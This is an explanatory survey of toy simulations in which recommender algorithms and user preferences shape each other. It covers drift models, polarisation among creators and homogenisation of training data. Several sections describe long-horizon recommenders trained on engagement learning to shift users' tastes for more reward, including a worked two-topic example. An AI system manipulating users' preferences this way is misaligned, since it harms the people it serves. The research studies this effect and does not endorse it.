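# Toy environments for modelling feedback loops between content recommendation and user preferences

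## The loop, and the parts of a simulated recommendation environment

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses what a user of an online platform sees, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or the products on a shop's front page. Developers train it on records of what users did with earlier recommendations, so its output helps produce the data used to train its next version. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as one in which people's choices determine the training data and the trained system's recommendations influence their later choices.

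The content people see may change what they want. If someone clicks on a cycling video and is then shown more, the recommender may have detected an existing interest, or watching the videos may make the person keener on cycling. The click record can look the same either way. Dean and Morgenstern observe in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) that many recommenders rest on the assumption that preferences do not change with the content people see. A toy environment is a small simulation that drops this assumption. The researcher represents each user's preferences as numbers, adds a rule for how the numbers change, and runs a recommender on the simulated users.

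### Why researchers simulate the loop

Nobody observes users' preferences directly on a real platform. A click is evidence of a preference, but it also depends on what else was on the screen and what the person had heard of. A viewer who discovers a new channel and watches its next ten videos has changed her behaviour, but what she wants may not have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives as one reason for working in simulation that real interactions never supply the true preferences needed to check an estimate.

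A simulation can run the same user twice from the same starting point, with a different recommender each time, which is impossible with a real person. Platforms do run A/B tests, which assign users at random to two recommenders and compare the groups. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), written from an industry perspective, calls these tests the gold standard because they give unbiased estimates of cause and effect under weak assumptions. But they compare group averages, so they cannot show how a particular user would have responded to the other recommender. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) considers the main attraction of simulation to be that two runs can differ in a single chosen respect, whereas data sets and live applications differ in many respects at once.

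Live tests have practical limits too. A platform can run only a few at a time, each may be expensive, and the results may not hold once conditions change, as *Simulations in Recommender Systems* acknowledges. Outsiders mostly cannot run them, which *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) attributes to the large user base they need and the high stakes. Old logs are easier to get, but a developer who scores a new recommender on a fixed log never sees how users would have responded to its recommendations. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives this as the reason for building a closed-loop simulation.

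There is also an ethical obstacle, because the direct way to test whether some recommenders make people more extreme is to expose people to them, which could harm those people. Carroll and colleagues mention the cost and the risk of side effects in gathering data with unsafe policies (a policy is a recommender's rule for choosing items). *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) points out that using simulated users avoids this risk.

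The same paper separates two uses of simulation that are easy to confuse: predicting how a particular system will behave, and showing that a mechanism can produce an effect. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to judge a proposed dam. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation had almost nothing in common with a real city, but it showed that one simple preference in each resident is enough to produce segregation across a whole map. The environments discussed here are like Schelling's model. They can show that a mechanism is sufficient for an effect, but not how often it operates in the real world.

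### Russell's argument

Much of the safety research on this loop goes back to an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He made it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and repeated it to a US Senate subcommittee in the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). Platforms train recommenders to maximise clicks or some other measure of engagement. One way to get more clicks from a person is to learn what she likes. Another is to change her, over many recommendations, into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, because a recommender that can predict her clicks can show her items she will click on. Training that rewards only the number of clicks does not favour the first way over the second. Russell adds that people with more extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so he expects even an algorithm with no political leaning to lead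 to polarisation.

The argument depends on three conditions. What people see must be able to change them. The change must raise clicks enough to be distinguishable from noise and from the easier gains of matching people's existing tastes. And the training must give an early recommendation credit for clicks that come much later. Russell appeals to common sense for the link between extremity and predictability. To support the claim that recommenders learn to manipulate, he cites "theoretical analysis and simulations", referring to the paper by Carroll and colleagues. He blames the lack of large-scale experiments on the secrecy of social media companies.

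That paper, which Russell co-authored, is more cautious than the testimony. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also acknowledged that they chose a set-up in which a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that this may not be true of every real setting. Much of the case therefore depends on simulations and the assumptions built into them.

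### The parts

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of such models. A user has a hidden state $u_t$ at step $t$. The recommender shows content $a_t$, and the user's state moves to $u_{t+1} = f(u_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ is noise. The recommender observes only a response, $y_t = g(u_t, a_t, w_t)$. It also has its own state, which it updates from the responses, so each side's output is the other's input.

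Their example is boredom. A viewer's attention halves at every step and then rises by the quality of the video shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If every video has quality $q$, attention settles at $2q$ and watch time at $2q^2$. Doubling the quality therefore quadruples watch time in the long run, whereas a model with fixed attention would predict only a doubling.

A simulated recommendation environment includes items, slates and user preferences. The items may be a short list of topics or points in a space; Carroll and colleagues describe each item by a vector $x$. A slate is the set of items the user sees at one step. Preferences are hidden numbers that determine how much the user values each kind of item. Carroll and colleagues represent them as a vector $u_t$ with as many entries as $x$. The value of an item is the product $u_t^\top x$, which is high when the two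 vectors point the same way.

A choice model turns preferences and a slate into a click. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, in which the probability of choosing $x$ from a slate of distinct items is proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$. Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks what she values most. If two items are worth 1 and 0.5 to her, she picks the better one about 62 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 88 per cent when $\beta = 4$. A simulation can therefore represent predictability in Russell's sense with a single parameter. If the builder lets that parameter vary with the user's tastes, some tastes will bring the recommender more reward than others.

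Choice models also differ in whether the user can ignore the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues give each simulated user a fixed probability of taking an item from the recommended list. The rest of the time she chooses for herself from a set of popular, familiar and unfamiliar items.

The drift rule is the equation that changes a user's preferences in response to recommended items. In the published models that Dean and colleagues surveyed, preferences often move towards the recommended content, but in some models they move away from it, and in others a memory of past items builds up into boredom or loyalty. Some of the models change preferences whenever an item is shown, and others only when the user selects it. Other simulations have no drift rule, so the recommender's estimates of its users change with the data while the users' preferences stay fixed. These simulations also contain a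 feedback loop, but Dean and colleagues exclude them from their survey.

The next parts are the recommender and its training objective, the score that training is meant to increase. The recommender may be retrained after every response or, as in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, only at the end of a block of steps.

People's tastes shift even without a recommender, so measuring how much the recommender changed them requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues consider two. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude baseline because any change from them counts as suspect. The second is how her preferences would have changed under a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The induced preference shift is the part of a change that would not have happened under the stated baseline.

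The last part is a measure of change, and small choices about it can change the result. Winecoff and colleagues tried to replicate a simulation that measured how far recommenders make similar users behave alike. The original study paired users by the algorithm's current estimates of their preferences, while the replication at first paired them by their true preferences, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would have. With pairing by true preferences, two of the standard algorithms made them less alike. The result can also depend on when change is measured. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared users at the end of their runs, heavier reliance on recommendations appeared to go with more varied individual consumption. But when they held reliance fixed and followed users over time, variety fell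 under every recommender they tried.

### Short-sighted and long-horizon training

A short-sighted, or myopic, recommender learns from the immediate response to each recommendation. It estimates which item the user is most likely to click now and shows that item. A long-horizon recommender learns from the sum of responses over many steps, so it may show an item that gets a poor response now if it leads to better responses later. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described short-sighted training as the traditional approach and the pursuit of long-term engagement as a growing trend, with published work from YouTube, Meta and others.

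The usual method for long horizons is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the recommender observes the user's history, chooses a slate and receives a reward, such as a click or a minute of viewing. Training adjusts the policy so that slates which led to a high total reward become more likely, including slates whose benefit came many steps later. It does not distinguish a benefit that came from learning about the user from one that came from changing her. If slates affect preferences and preferences affect later clicks, the recommender has a control incentive on those preferences, a term Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) use in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Reinforcement learning also makes heavy use of simulators, and Dean and colleagues warn that these often simplify how recommenders shape viewers.

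A recommender trained only on immediate reward does not plan to change a user's preferences, but it can still change them a lot if each of its choices happens to push them in the same direction.

### A two-topic example

Suppose there are two topics, A and B. The user's interest in A is $p$ and her interest in B is $1-p$. At each step the recommender shows her one topic, and she clicks with probability equal to her interest in it. Showing her a topic raises her interest in it by a tenth of the gap between that interest and 1, so $p$ becomes $0.9p + 0.1$ after A and $0.9p$ after B.

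She starts at $p = 0.55$, slightly favouring A. A short-sighted recommender that already knows which topic she prefers shows her A, which increases her interest in A, so it shows A again. After ten steps her interest in A is $1 - 0.45 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.84. A baseline recommender that picks either topic at random with equal probability leaves her at an expected 0.52. The induced shift is the difference between the two, about 0.33. The change from her starting point is only 0.29, because the baseline recommender also shifts preferences, pulling everyone towards an even split under this rule.

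The drift also increases clicks. Always showing A yields an expected 7.1 clicks in ten steps, compared with 5.5 if her interest had stayed at 0.55 and 5 for the random recommender. The short-sighted recommender gets the extra clicks even though it doesn't plan for them.

So far, a long-horizon recommender would behave the same way, since A is the better choice both now and later. The two recommenders differ if a click on B brings 1.2 minutes of viewing, a click on A brings 1 minute, and both are trained on minutes. At the first step, A offers 0.55 expected minutes and B offers 0.54, so the short-sighted recommender shows A. It continues to do so and totals 7.1 minutes over the ten steps. Showing B every time starts slightly worse but totals 7.7. A recommender trained on the ten-step total would learn to show B, and would turn a user who mildly favoured A into one whose interest in B is 0.81.

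The simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, at a rate set to one tenth, so neither result is a discovery about people. The results show how each recommender uses that assumption. The short-sighted one amplifies a small initial preference, and the long-horizon one overrides it when the other topic yields more reward. If users instead tired of what they saw, always showing the favourite would not raise anyone's interest in it from 0.55 to 0.84.

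## Models in which a short-sighted recommender amplifies existing tastes

In the two-topic example, always showing the current favourite strengthened a mild preference, even though the recommender did not plan ahead. Several mathematical models generalise this effect. Their results differ on whether more varied recommendations slow it down or speed it up, because the models rest on different assumptions about how people respond to what they see.

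### Interest that grows without limit

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item $a$ by a single number, $\mu_t(a)$. Large positive values mean strong interest, and large negative values mean strong dislike. The model, built at DeepMind, separates two ideas that people often confuse. "Echo chamber" refers to how the user's interest changes with repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" to the recommender's narrow selection. To isolate the echo chamber, Jiang and colleagues ask how a user's interest in an item changes if she sees that same item forever.

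A user's interests are called degenerate if their distance from the starting point, $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert$, eventually exceeds every bound. Under weak degeneracy the distance may shrink again between peaks, whereas strong degeneracy requires it to tend to infinity.

The simplest version has no noise: $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is positive, interest moves away from the balance point $-b/k$ exponentially, with the distance doubling about every seven steps when $k = 0.1$. If $k$ is between $-2$ and 0, interest settles at the balance point however often the item appears. The sign of $k$ is a property of the user, so the recommender controls only how often the update is applied.

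With noise, the theorem on weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Even a user whose interest tends to return to the middle meets this condition, and over unlimited time a long enough run of random changes in one direction will carry her interest past any bound. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of amplification.

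The theorem on strong degeneracy needs further assumptions. Each step must have a limited size, very high interest must rise on average by at least some fixed amount, and very low interest must fall in the same way. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with certainty. These assumptions are close to the conclusion, because they mean that someone who already likes an item very much will, on average, like it more each time she sees it, and that this effect never fades.

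Jiang and colleagues then simulated a pool of 100 items with five on each slate. The user clicks on an item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, where $\mu$ is her current interest in it. A click adds $\delta(a)$ to her interest and a missed click subtracts it, with $\delta(a)$ drawn at random between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ for each item. They state that interest in every item must diverge, but their theorem covers only items with positive $\delta$. When $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers her interest and a missed click raises it, so her interest drifts back towards zero.

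They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps:

- The Random Model picks items at random.
- The Oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
- UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard learning methods, estimate her interests from clicks while still trying items they are unsure about.
- The Optimal Oracle knows $\delta$ and shows the items with the highest values.

The Optimal Oracle moved interests fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and the Random Model. Both the slates and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items under every model except the Random Model. The distance measure exaggerates the later movement in interests, though. A user with an interest of 5 already clicks 99.3 per cent of the time, so further growth barely changes what she does.

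Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking made interests move faster, because the noiseless Oracle kept showing whatever ranked highest at the start, while noise brought up items with a larger $\delta$. Beyond that point, interests moved more slowly as the noise increased. Even choosing items at random did not stop the drift, since each of the 100 items still appeared once every 20 steps on average.

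A larger pool slowed the change in users' interests under the Random Model and the two learning methods, which spread their slates over more items, but sped it up under both oracles. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration together with a pool that grows at least in proportion to time, which would let a platform cap how often anyone sees the same item. In their tests over 10,000 steps, a pool that grew with the square root of time was enough for interests to level off under the Random Model and nearly level off under UCB. Under Thompson sampling, interests levelled off only when the pool grew in proportion to time. No growth rate helped with the oracles, because they kept recommending the same favourites.

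Even in the Random Model, the drift slows but does not stop, so "levelled off" overstates the change. With square-root growth, each original item would have appeared about 130 times by the end, compared with 500 in a fixed pool, and would keep appearing.

### Drift inside a matrix factorisation recommender

Items in that model are unrelated, so a click on one cycling video doesn't help predict a click on another. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that real recommenders depend on connections between items. Their model, developed at Harvard and Facebook, uses matrix factorisation.

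Matrix factorisation starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. The method finds a short list of numbers $u$ for each user and $x$ for each item, so that the product $u^\top x$ is close to the known ratings, and uses the same product to predict the missing ones. If the lists have 15 entries, a user's response to one film changes that user's 15 numbers and therefore the predictions for other films with similar features.

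The item lists stay fixed. The recommender gives item $x$ a score $s = u_t^\top x$ and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It shows the item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$. This $\beta$ is a setting of the recommender, whereas the $\beta$ in Carroll and colleagues' choice model described the user. At $\beta = 0$ the recommender picks uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always showing the top-scoring item. After each response, it adjusts $u_t$ to fit that response.

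The user's true probability of liking the item differs from the prediction:

$$\pi_t(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma \,\min\{\sigma(s),\, 1-\sigma(s)\}\; r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}.$$

The sensitivity $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the drift function, which is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. It peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then shrinks, on the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.7, the recommender predicts a 67 per cent chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 83 per cent. She likes more of these items than predicted, so the recommender raises her score for them, which raises the true chance again. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1 per cent, close to the true value of 88.6.

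Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary in every feature, the length of $u_t$ grows at every step from any starting point except zero. The theorem concerns the average update and implies that the recommender and the user never reach a stable equilibrium. The result depends on how the model defines the user. Her true preferences are a function of the recommender's estimate and are always slightly more extreme, so the estimate can never match them. Even if the initial estimate of her tastes were wrong, the formula would derive her true tastes from it.

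They also make the stronger claim that, if the item features are uncorrelated, every score should move further from zero and keep its sign. The proof works only when there are no more items than features, but the model assumes far more items than features. With a large catalogue, a change in $u_t$ that raises one score can lower another, and a weak score can change sign.

The simulations used 100,000 artificial items, and also films and songs from the MovieLens and Yahoo rating data. The real ratings supplied only the items and starting points, and the simulated users changed by the assumed formula. The length of $u_t$ grew in every case, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. More sensitive users drifted faster. A higher $\beta$ concentrated the recommendations more quickly on items that matched the initial estimate. When the recommender learned from 30 individual responses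 per step instead of the average update, $u_t$ still grew, but the narrowing of recommendations was less clear and varied widely between runs.

Another set of runs concerned rare, problematic content. Its share of the catalogue, $\alpha$, was first set at 1 per cent, in line with estimates for real platforms. For users whose estimated preferences were positive on every feature, the chance of seeing such content kept rising, even when $\alpha$ was 0.1 per cent. Ordinary items close to a user's initial tastes acted as a "bridge", which Kalimeris and colleagues compare to borderline posts that introduce people to worse ones.

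The set-up guarantees much of this. Problematic items had values between 0.8 and 1 on all 15 features, while ordinary items had values between $-1$ and 0.8, so for these users every problematic item outscored every ordinary one. The runs show that rarity alone gives little protection when a recommender favours high scores, but they cannot show that an interest in ordinary content leads people to problematic content.

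Kalimeris and colleagues consider two remedies, which are removing problematic items for everyone and making the recommender adjust more slowly to each user. Slower adjustment reduced both the drift and the narrowing in simulation. But in this model the user's preferences follow the recommender's estimate, so slowing changes in the estimate necessarily slows changes in the preferences.

They could not change the learning rate of a working system, so they tested a simpler intervention on Facebook. They chose users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of these users they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its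 likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. This suggests that the original scores overestimated how much these users wanted to see such videos, but it is not evidence for the drift function, because the test did not measure preferences.

### Moving towards what one likes and away from what one dislikes

Dean and Morgenstern give the user preferences of her own, separate from any estimate. Her preferences $p_t$ and each item $q$ are vectors of length 1, so only their directions matter. Her affinity for an item is $p_t^\top q$, which runs from $-1$ to 1. After she sees item $q_t$, her preferences become

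$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If she likes the item she moves towards it, and if she dislikes it she moves away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Suppose a user starts at $p_0 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the item is $q = (1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Her affinity is 0.6, so the update adds 0.3 to the first coordinate and gives $(0.9, 0.8)$. Rescaling to length 1 gives about $(0.75, 0.66)$, so her affinity rises from 0.6 to 0.75 in one step. A user who started at $(-0.6, 0.8)$ would move to about $(-0.75, 0.66)$ after seeing the same item.

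Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommender shows the same item for ever, the user converges to $q$ when her initial affinity is positive and to $-q$ when it is negative. With a constant step size, their proof gives the exact path:

$$\frac{1}{(p_t^\top q)^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{(p_0^\top q)^2} - 1\right).$$

In the example, affinity reaches 0.985 after five steps.

This makes maximising reward almost trivial. If the reward at each step is the user's affinity for the item, the best possible reward is 1. A recommender that always shows the item above falls short by 0.4 at the first step, 0.25 at the second and 0.14 at the third, and its total shortfall never exceeds about 0.92. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall is bounded for any item the user likes even slightly at the start. The recommender only needs to learn whether her affinity for one item is positive,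 and a brief trial period is enough if two items point in suitably different directions. A high average reward therefore doesn't show that the recommender learned her initial tastes.

In earlier work on opinion dynamics, which Dean and Morgenstern build on, the same drift rule drives a whole population to two opposite poles when everyone sees the same content. With personalised recommendations, each user instead moves towards her own item. If there are fewer items than users, users with slightly different tastes gather around the nearest item and the differences between them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety mode collapse, and it can happen without polarisation.

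They then change the recommender's goal to keeping $p_t$ close to $p_0$. Showing the closest available item does not achieve this, because the user's preferences gradually shift to match that item. Showing a random mixture of items can work if their pulls on her preferences cancel out.

Suppose two items lie 30 degrees either side of a user's initial preferences and the recommender picks each half of the time. In the long run, her preferences align with the leading eigenvector of the average of $qq^\top$, where $q$ is the recommended item's vector. This average is 0.75 along her initial direction and 0.25 at right angles to it, so she stays near where she began. If the items lie 60 degrees either side, the two values swap and the same policy pushes her away. The policy therefore keeps her near her initial preferences only if the available items surround them fairly closely.

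The stable mixture at 30 degrees earns an average reward of about 0.87, whereas showing either item forever would eventually earn almost 1. Training a recommender on affinity would therefore not favour the mixture.

The stability theorem holds with high probability and requires each new item to affect the user less than the one before. With a constant step size, her preferences keep fluctuating. The recommender must also know her initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that noiseless responses to a varied enough set of items can in principle reveal them, even though each item shown changes her preferences. They leave a working method for noisy responses to future research.

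All these results depend on liking that feeds on itself, and they would not hold for users who grow bored.

### When creators adapt as well

On real platforms the items change too, because creators respond to their audiences. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds creators to Dean and Morgenstern's model and gives each one a direction, like a user. At every step the recommender matches each user with one creator at random, with closer matches more likely. The user moves by a generalised version of that model's rule. The creator moves towards the average direction of the users who saw the work, with the sign flipped for those who disliked it.

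Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, then from almost any starting point the whole population ends in one tight cluster or in two opposite ones. The theorem also assumes that there is a limit on how fast users and creators can move, and that anything a user likes or dislikes shifts her preferences by some minimum amount.

The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to a polarised state, which then stays polarised. Since every match has a positive chance of being made, such a sequence must eventually occur.

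"Eventually" could be a very long time. With 50 creators, 100 users and $\beta = 1$, the proof guarantees only that a particular set of matches in one step has a probability of at least about $10^{-257}$. The evidence that polarisation happens within a reasonable time comes from simulations with those numbers and without the assumption of a minimum shift, nearly all of which polarised within 1,000 steps.

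The same simulations tested whether a narrower choice could prevent it, by letting the recommender pick only from each user's closest matches.

| Creators eligible for each user | Alignment among creators (1 = fully polarised) | Variety shown to each user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Alignment is the average absolute value of $v_i^\top v_k$ over pairs of creators. Creators placed at random in this ten-dimensional space would have an alignment of 0.27. Restricting every user to her single best match therefore preserved the platform's diversity but gave each user no variety. When all creators were eligible to be recommended to each user, they received reactions from much the same audience and so moved in similar directions.

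Jiang and colleagues recommend random exploration, which slows the drift of users' preferences in their model. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a well-chosen random mixture can hold those preferences still. But Lin and colleagues prove that polarisation occurs when creators adapt and everyone gets some random exposure. A measure to increase diversity that works with a fixed catalogue may therefore backfire once creators respond to it. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when some of a user's features, such as those representing age, were fixed. They suggest this is one reason real platforms are less polarised than their theorem predicts.

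*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of resistance into the drift rule. At each step, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of what she sees, what her social contacts think and her initial opinion. The weight on her initial opinion never falls to zero, so complete consensus is impossible unless everyone began by agreeing. The model also has no repulsion, so people move towards whatever they see, even if they disagree with it.

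Creators still form clusters in this model when the recommender maximises only the match between users and content. Clustering grows with the weight that users give to recommended content. Schüepp and colleagues propose considering a user's wider social network when choosing what to show her. Including more distant connections produced fewer clusters but a poorer match for each user.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, set out a common framework for such models, in which the recommender, users and creators are three linked systems, each with its own state. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that opinions in these models, including the one by Lin and colleagues, change by a mathematical rule, which leaves out any effect of what people write to one another.

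## Loops in the training data when tastes stay fixed

In all the models so far, seeing an item changes how much a user wants it. Recommendations can narrow what people consume even when tastes stay fixed, because the clicks a recommender learns from depend on what it showed.

In this version of the earlier two-topic example, the user's interest stays at 0.55 in A and 0.45 in B however often she sees either. The recommender starts by showing each topic half the time, so 55 per cent of her clicks go to A. At each retraining, it sets each topic's share of the recommendations to that topic's share of her latest clicks. This multiplies the odds of showing A by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, each time. After ten retrainings, the recommender shows A 88 per cent of the time, and A gets 90 per cent of her clicks.

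Her preferences have not changed, and she still clicks on A 55 per cent of the times she sees it. Anyone who saw only the click log would wrongly conclude from the shift in her clicks that she had become much keener on A, because they would be counting clicks without dividing by the number of times each topic appeared.

### Retraining when the true utilities are known

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this effect in simulated communities of 100 users. Each user has 20 preference weights and each item has 20 attributes. The simulation draws these values at random once and then keeps them fixed. Some preferences are much more common than others, and most items have only a few strong attributes. An item's utility, or how much a user gets out of consuming it, is a number between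 0 and 1, very close to the dot product of the user's preference weights and the item's attributes.

The user knows about 98 per cent of this utility before she chooses, so recommendations give her little new information. The recommender influences her through the order of the list. She picks the item with the highest value of $n^{-0.8}P$, where $n$ is its position and $P$ is the part of its utility that she knows. The tenth position has a weight of 0.16, so she would choose an item with $P = 0.10$ at the top of the list over one with $P = 0.60$ in tenth place. She consumes one item per step and never the same item twice. Ten new items arrive at every step, and the platform mixes them into every user's list.

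Chaney and colleagues compared four standard recommenders with a random one and an "ideal" one that ranks items by their true utility. The standard recommenders rank items by overall popularity, by matching attributes (content filtering), by what a user's social contacts consumed (social filtering), or by matrix factorisation. The study used two training schedules. The first trains each recommender once, after 50 start-up steps in which users see only new items in random order, and then runs for 50 more steps. The second has ten start-up steps and then retrains at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the data so far. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.

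To measure homogeneity, Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the one the recommender considers most similar and calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that either has. Two users with ten items each, five of them shared, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items anyway, so the researchers subtract the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

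When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then disappeared. With repeated training, similar users became more alike than under the ideal recommender for every recommender except the random one, and the difference kept growing. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, the popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. Retraining may not explain all of the difference between the two schedules, because the repeated schedule also used a fifth as much start-up data and ran recommendations for 90 steps instead of 50.

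Users who overlapped more with their nearest neighbour tended to get less utility relative to the ideal recommender. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a recommender that summarises everyone with a few numbers describes them badly. The decreased utility in the paper's title is relative to an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true utilities, so it does not mean that users would have been better off without recommendations.

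Homogeneity among users is also distinct from inequality among items. Chaney and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are consumed equally often and approaches 1 as consumption concentrates on a few. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised similar users to about the same degree, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items.

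The loop also distorts evaluation, because data collected under one recommender bias later tests towards similar recommenders. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, whose widely used film ratings come from a site that runs collaborative filtering. In a preliminary test, they reweighted the training data to correct for what users had been shown, using the same principle as dividing clicks by appearances in the two-topic example. With repeated training, this could raise utility while reducing homogeneity.

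Winecoff and colleagues found that pairing users differently in this simulation reversed the result for two algorithms. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a software library for such simulations, reports a replication with 400 trials per recommender, compared with ten in the original. The replication kept the original pairing and again found much more homogenisation under repeated training. The replication team worked from the published description, which was ambiguous on points such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance. They tried many interpretations and kept the one whose results came closest to the original, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent match would be.

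The same team then let the creators of new items adapt to what users had just consumed. Each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, including the random one, even though users' tastes were still fixed. The Jaccard index can miss this narrowing. If two users are each loyal to a different creator and the creators' work becomes more alike, the users still share no items, so the index stays at zero.

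### Simulations that start from real purchases

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, replaced the invented histories with real ones from Amazon customers who had volunteered their purchase records. The first six months of data train the recommender and set up a scoring function for each user's own choices. The simulation then runs for two years:

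1. On each simulated day, the customers who bought something on that day in the real data become active, and each buys as many items as she really did.
2. For each item in her basket, she follows the recommender with probability $\eta$, the adoption rate. She then draws from its list of 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely.
3. Otherwise she draws from her own candidate set according to her own scoring function. The set is 40 per cent items popular with everyone, 40 per cent items she has bought most often, and 20 per cent random items she has never bought.
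4. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the purchases that the simulation has produced.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues used the same design with a partly different set of recommenders and added listening histories from the music site Last.fm. The Amazon "items" in both papers are product categories, such as coffee or vitamins. The table shows how the simulation's state after two years changes as adoption rises from 0 to 1.

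| | Amazon, 2025 paper | Amazon, 2026 paper | Last.fm, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and items | 2,191 customers, 1,561 categories | 1,021 customers, 1,448 categories | 366 listeners, 9,254 artists |
| Recommenders | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Individual diversity | Higher; Gini down 11 to 35% | Small changes, higher under some recommenders | Sharply higher under all |
| Collective diversity | Lower under most, by up to 28% | Generally lower; Gini from 0.71 to 0.95 in one case | Little change |
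| Similarity between users | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled under three recommenders | At most about 15% higher |

Individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates how varied each person's consumption is from how much people differ from one another. If everyone divides their purchases equally among the same 20 categories, each person's basket is varied but identical to everyone else's. Something close to this happened in the 2025 simulation under LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and items. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of everything else stopped. Individual diversity rose, and similarity between users more than doubled.

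The individual Gini is also limited to items a person has bought at least once, so a customer who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as one who buys 200 different items once each. For a related reason, Barlacchi and colleagues warn against reading one of their Last.fm results as exploration. Listeners' Gini fell under the SpectralCF recommender because they spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

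How much purchases concentrated depended heavily on the recommender. In the 2026 simulation of Amazon, SpectralCF raised the collective Gini from 0.71 to 0.95, and BPR and DCN-V2 also raised it steeply. In the accuracy test before the loop began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered under 2 per cent of the catalogue, DCN-V2's about 4 per cent and BPR's about 7 per cent, while each of the other five recommenders covered at least 39 per cent. A recommender that draws on so few categories would concentrate purchases even if it never retrained.

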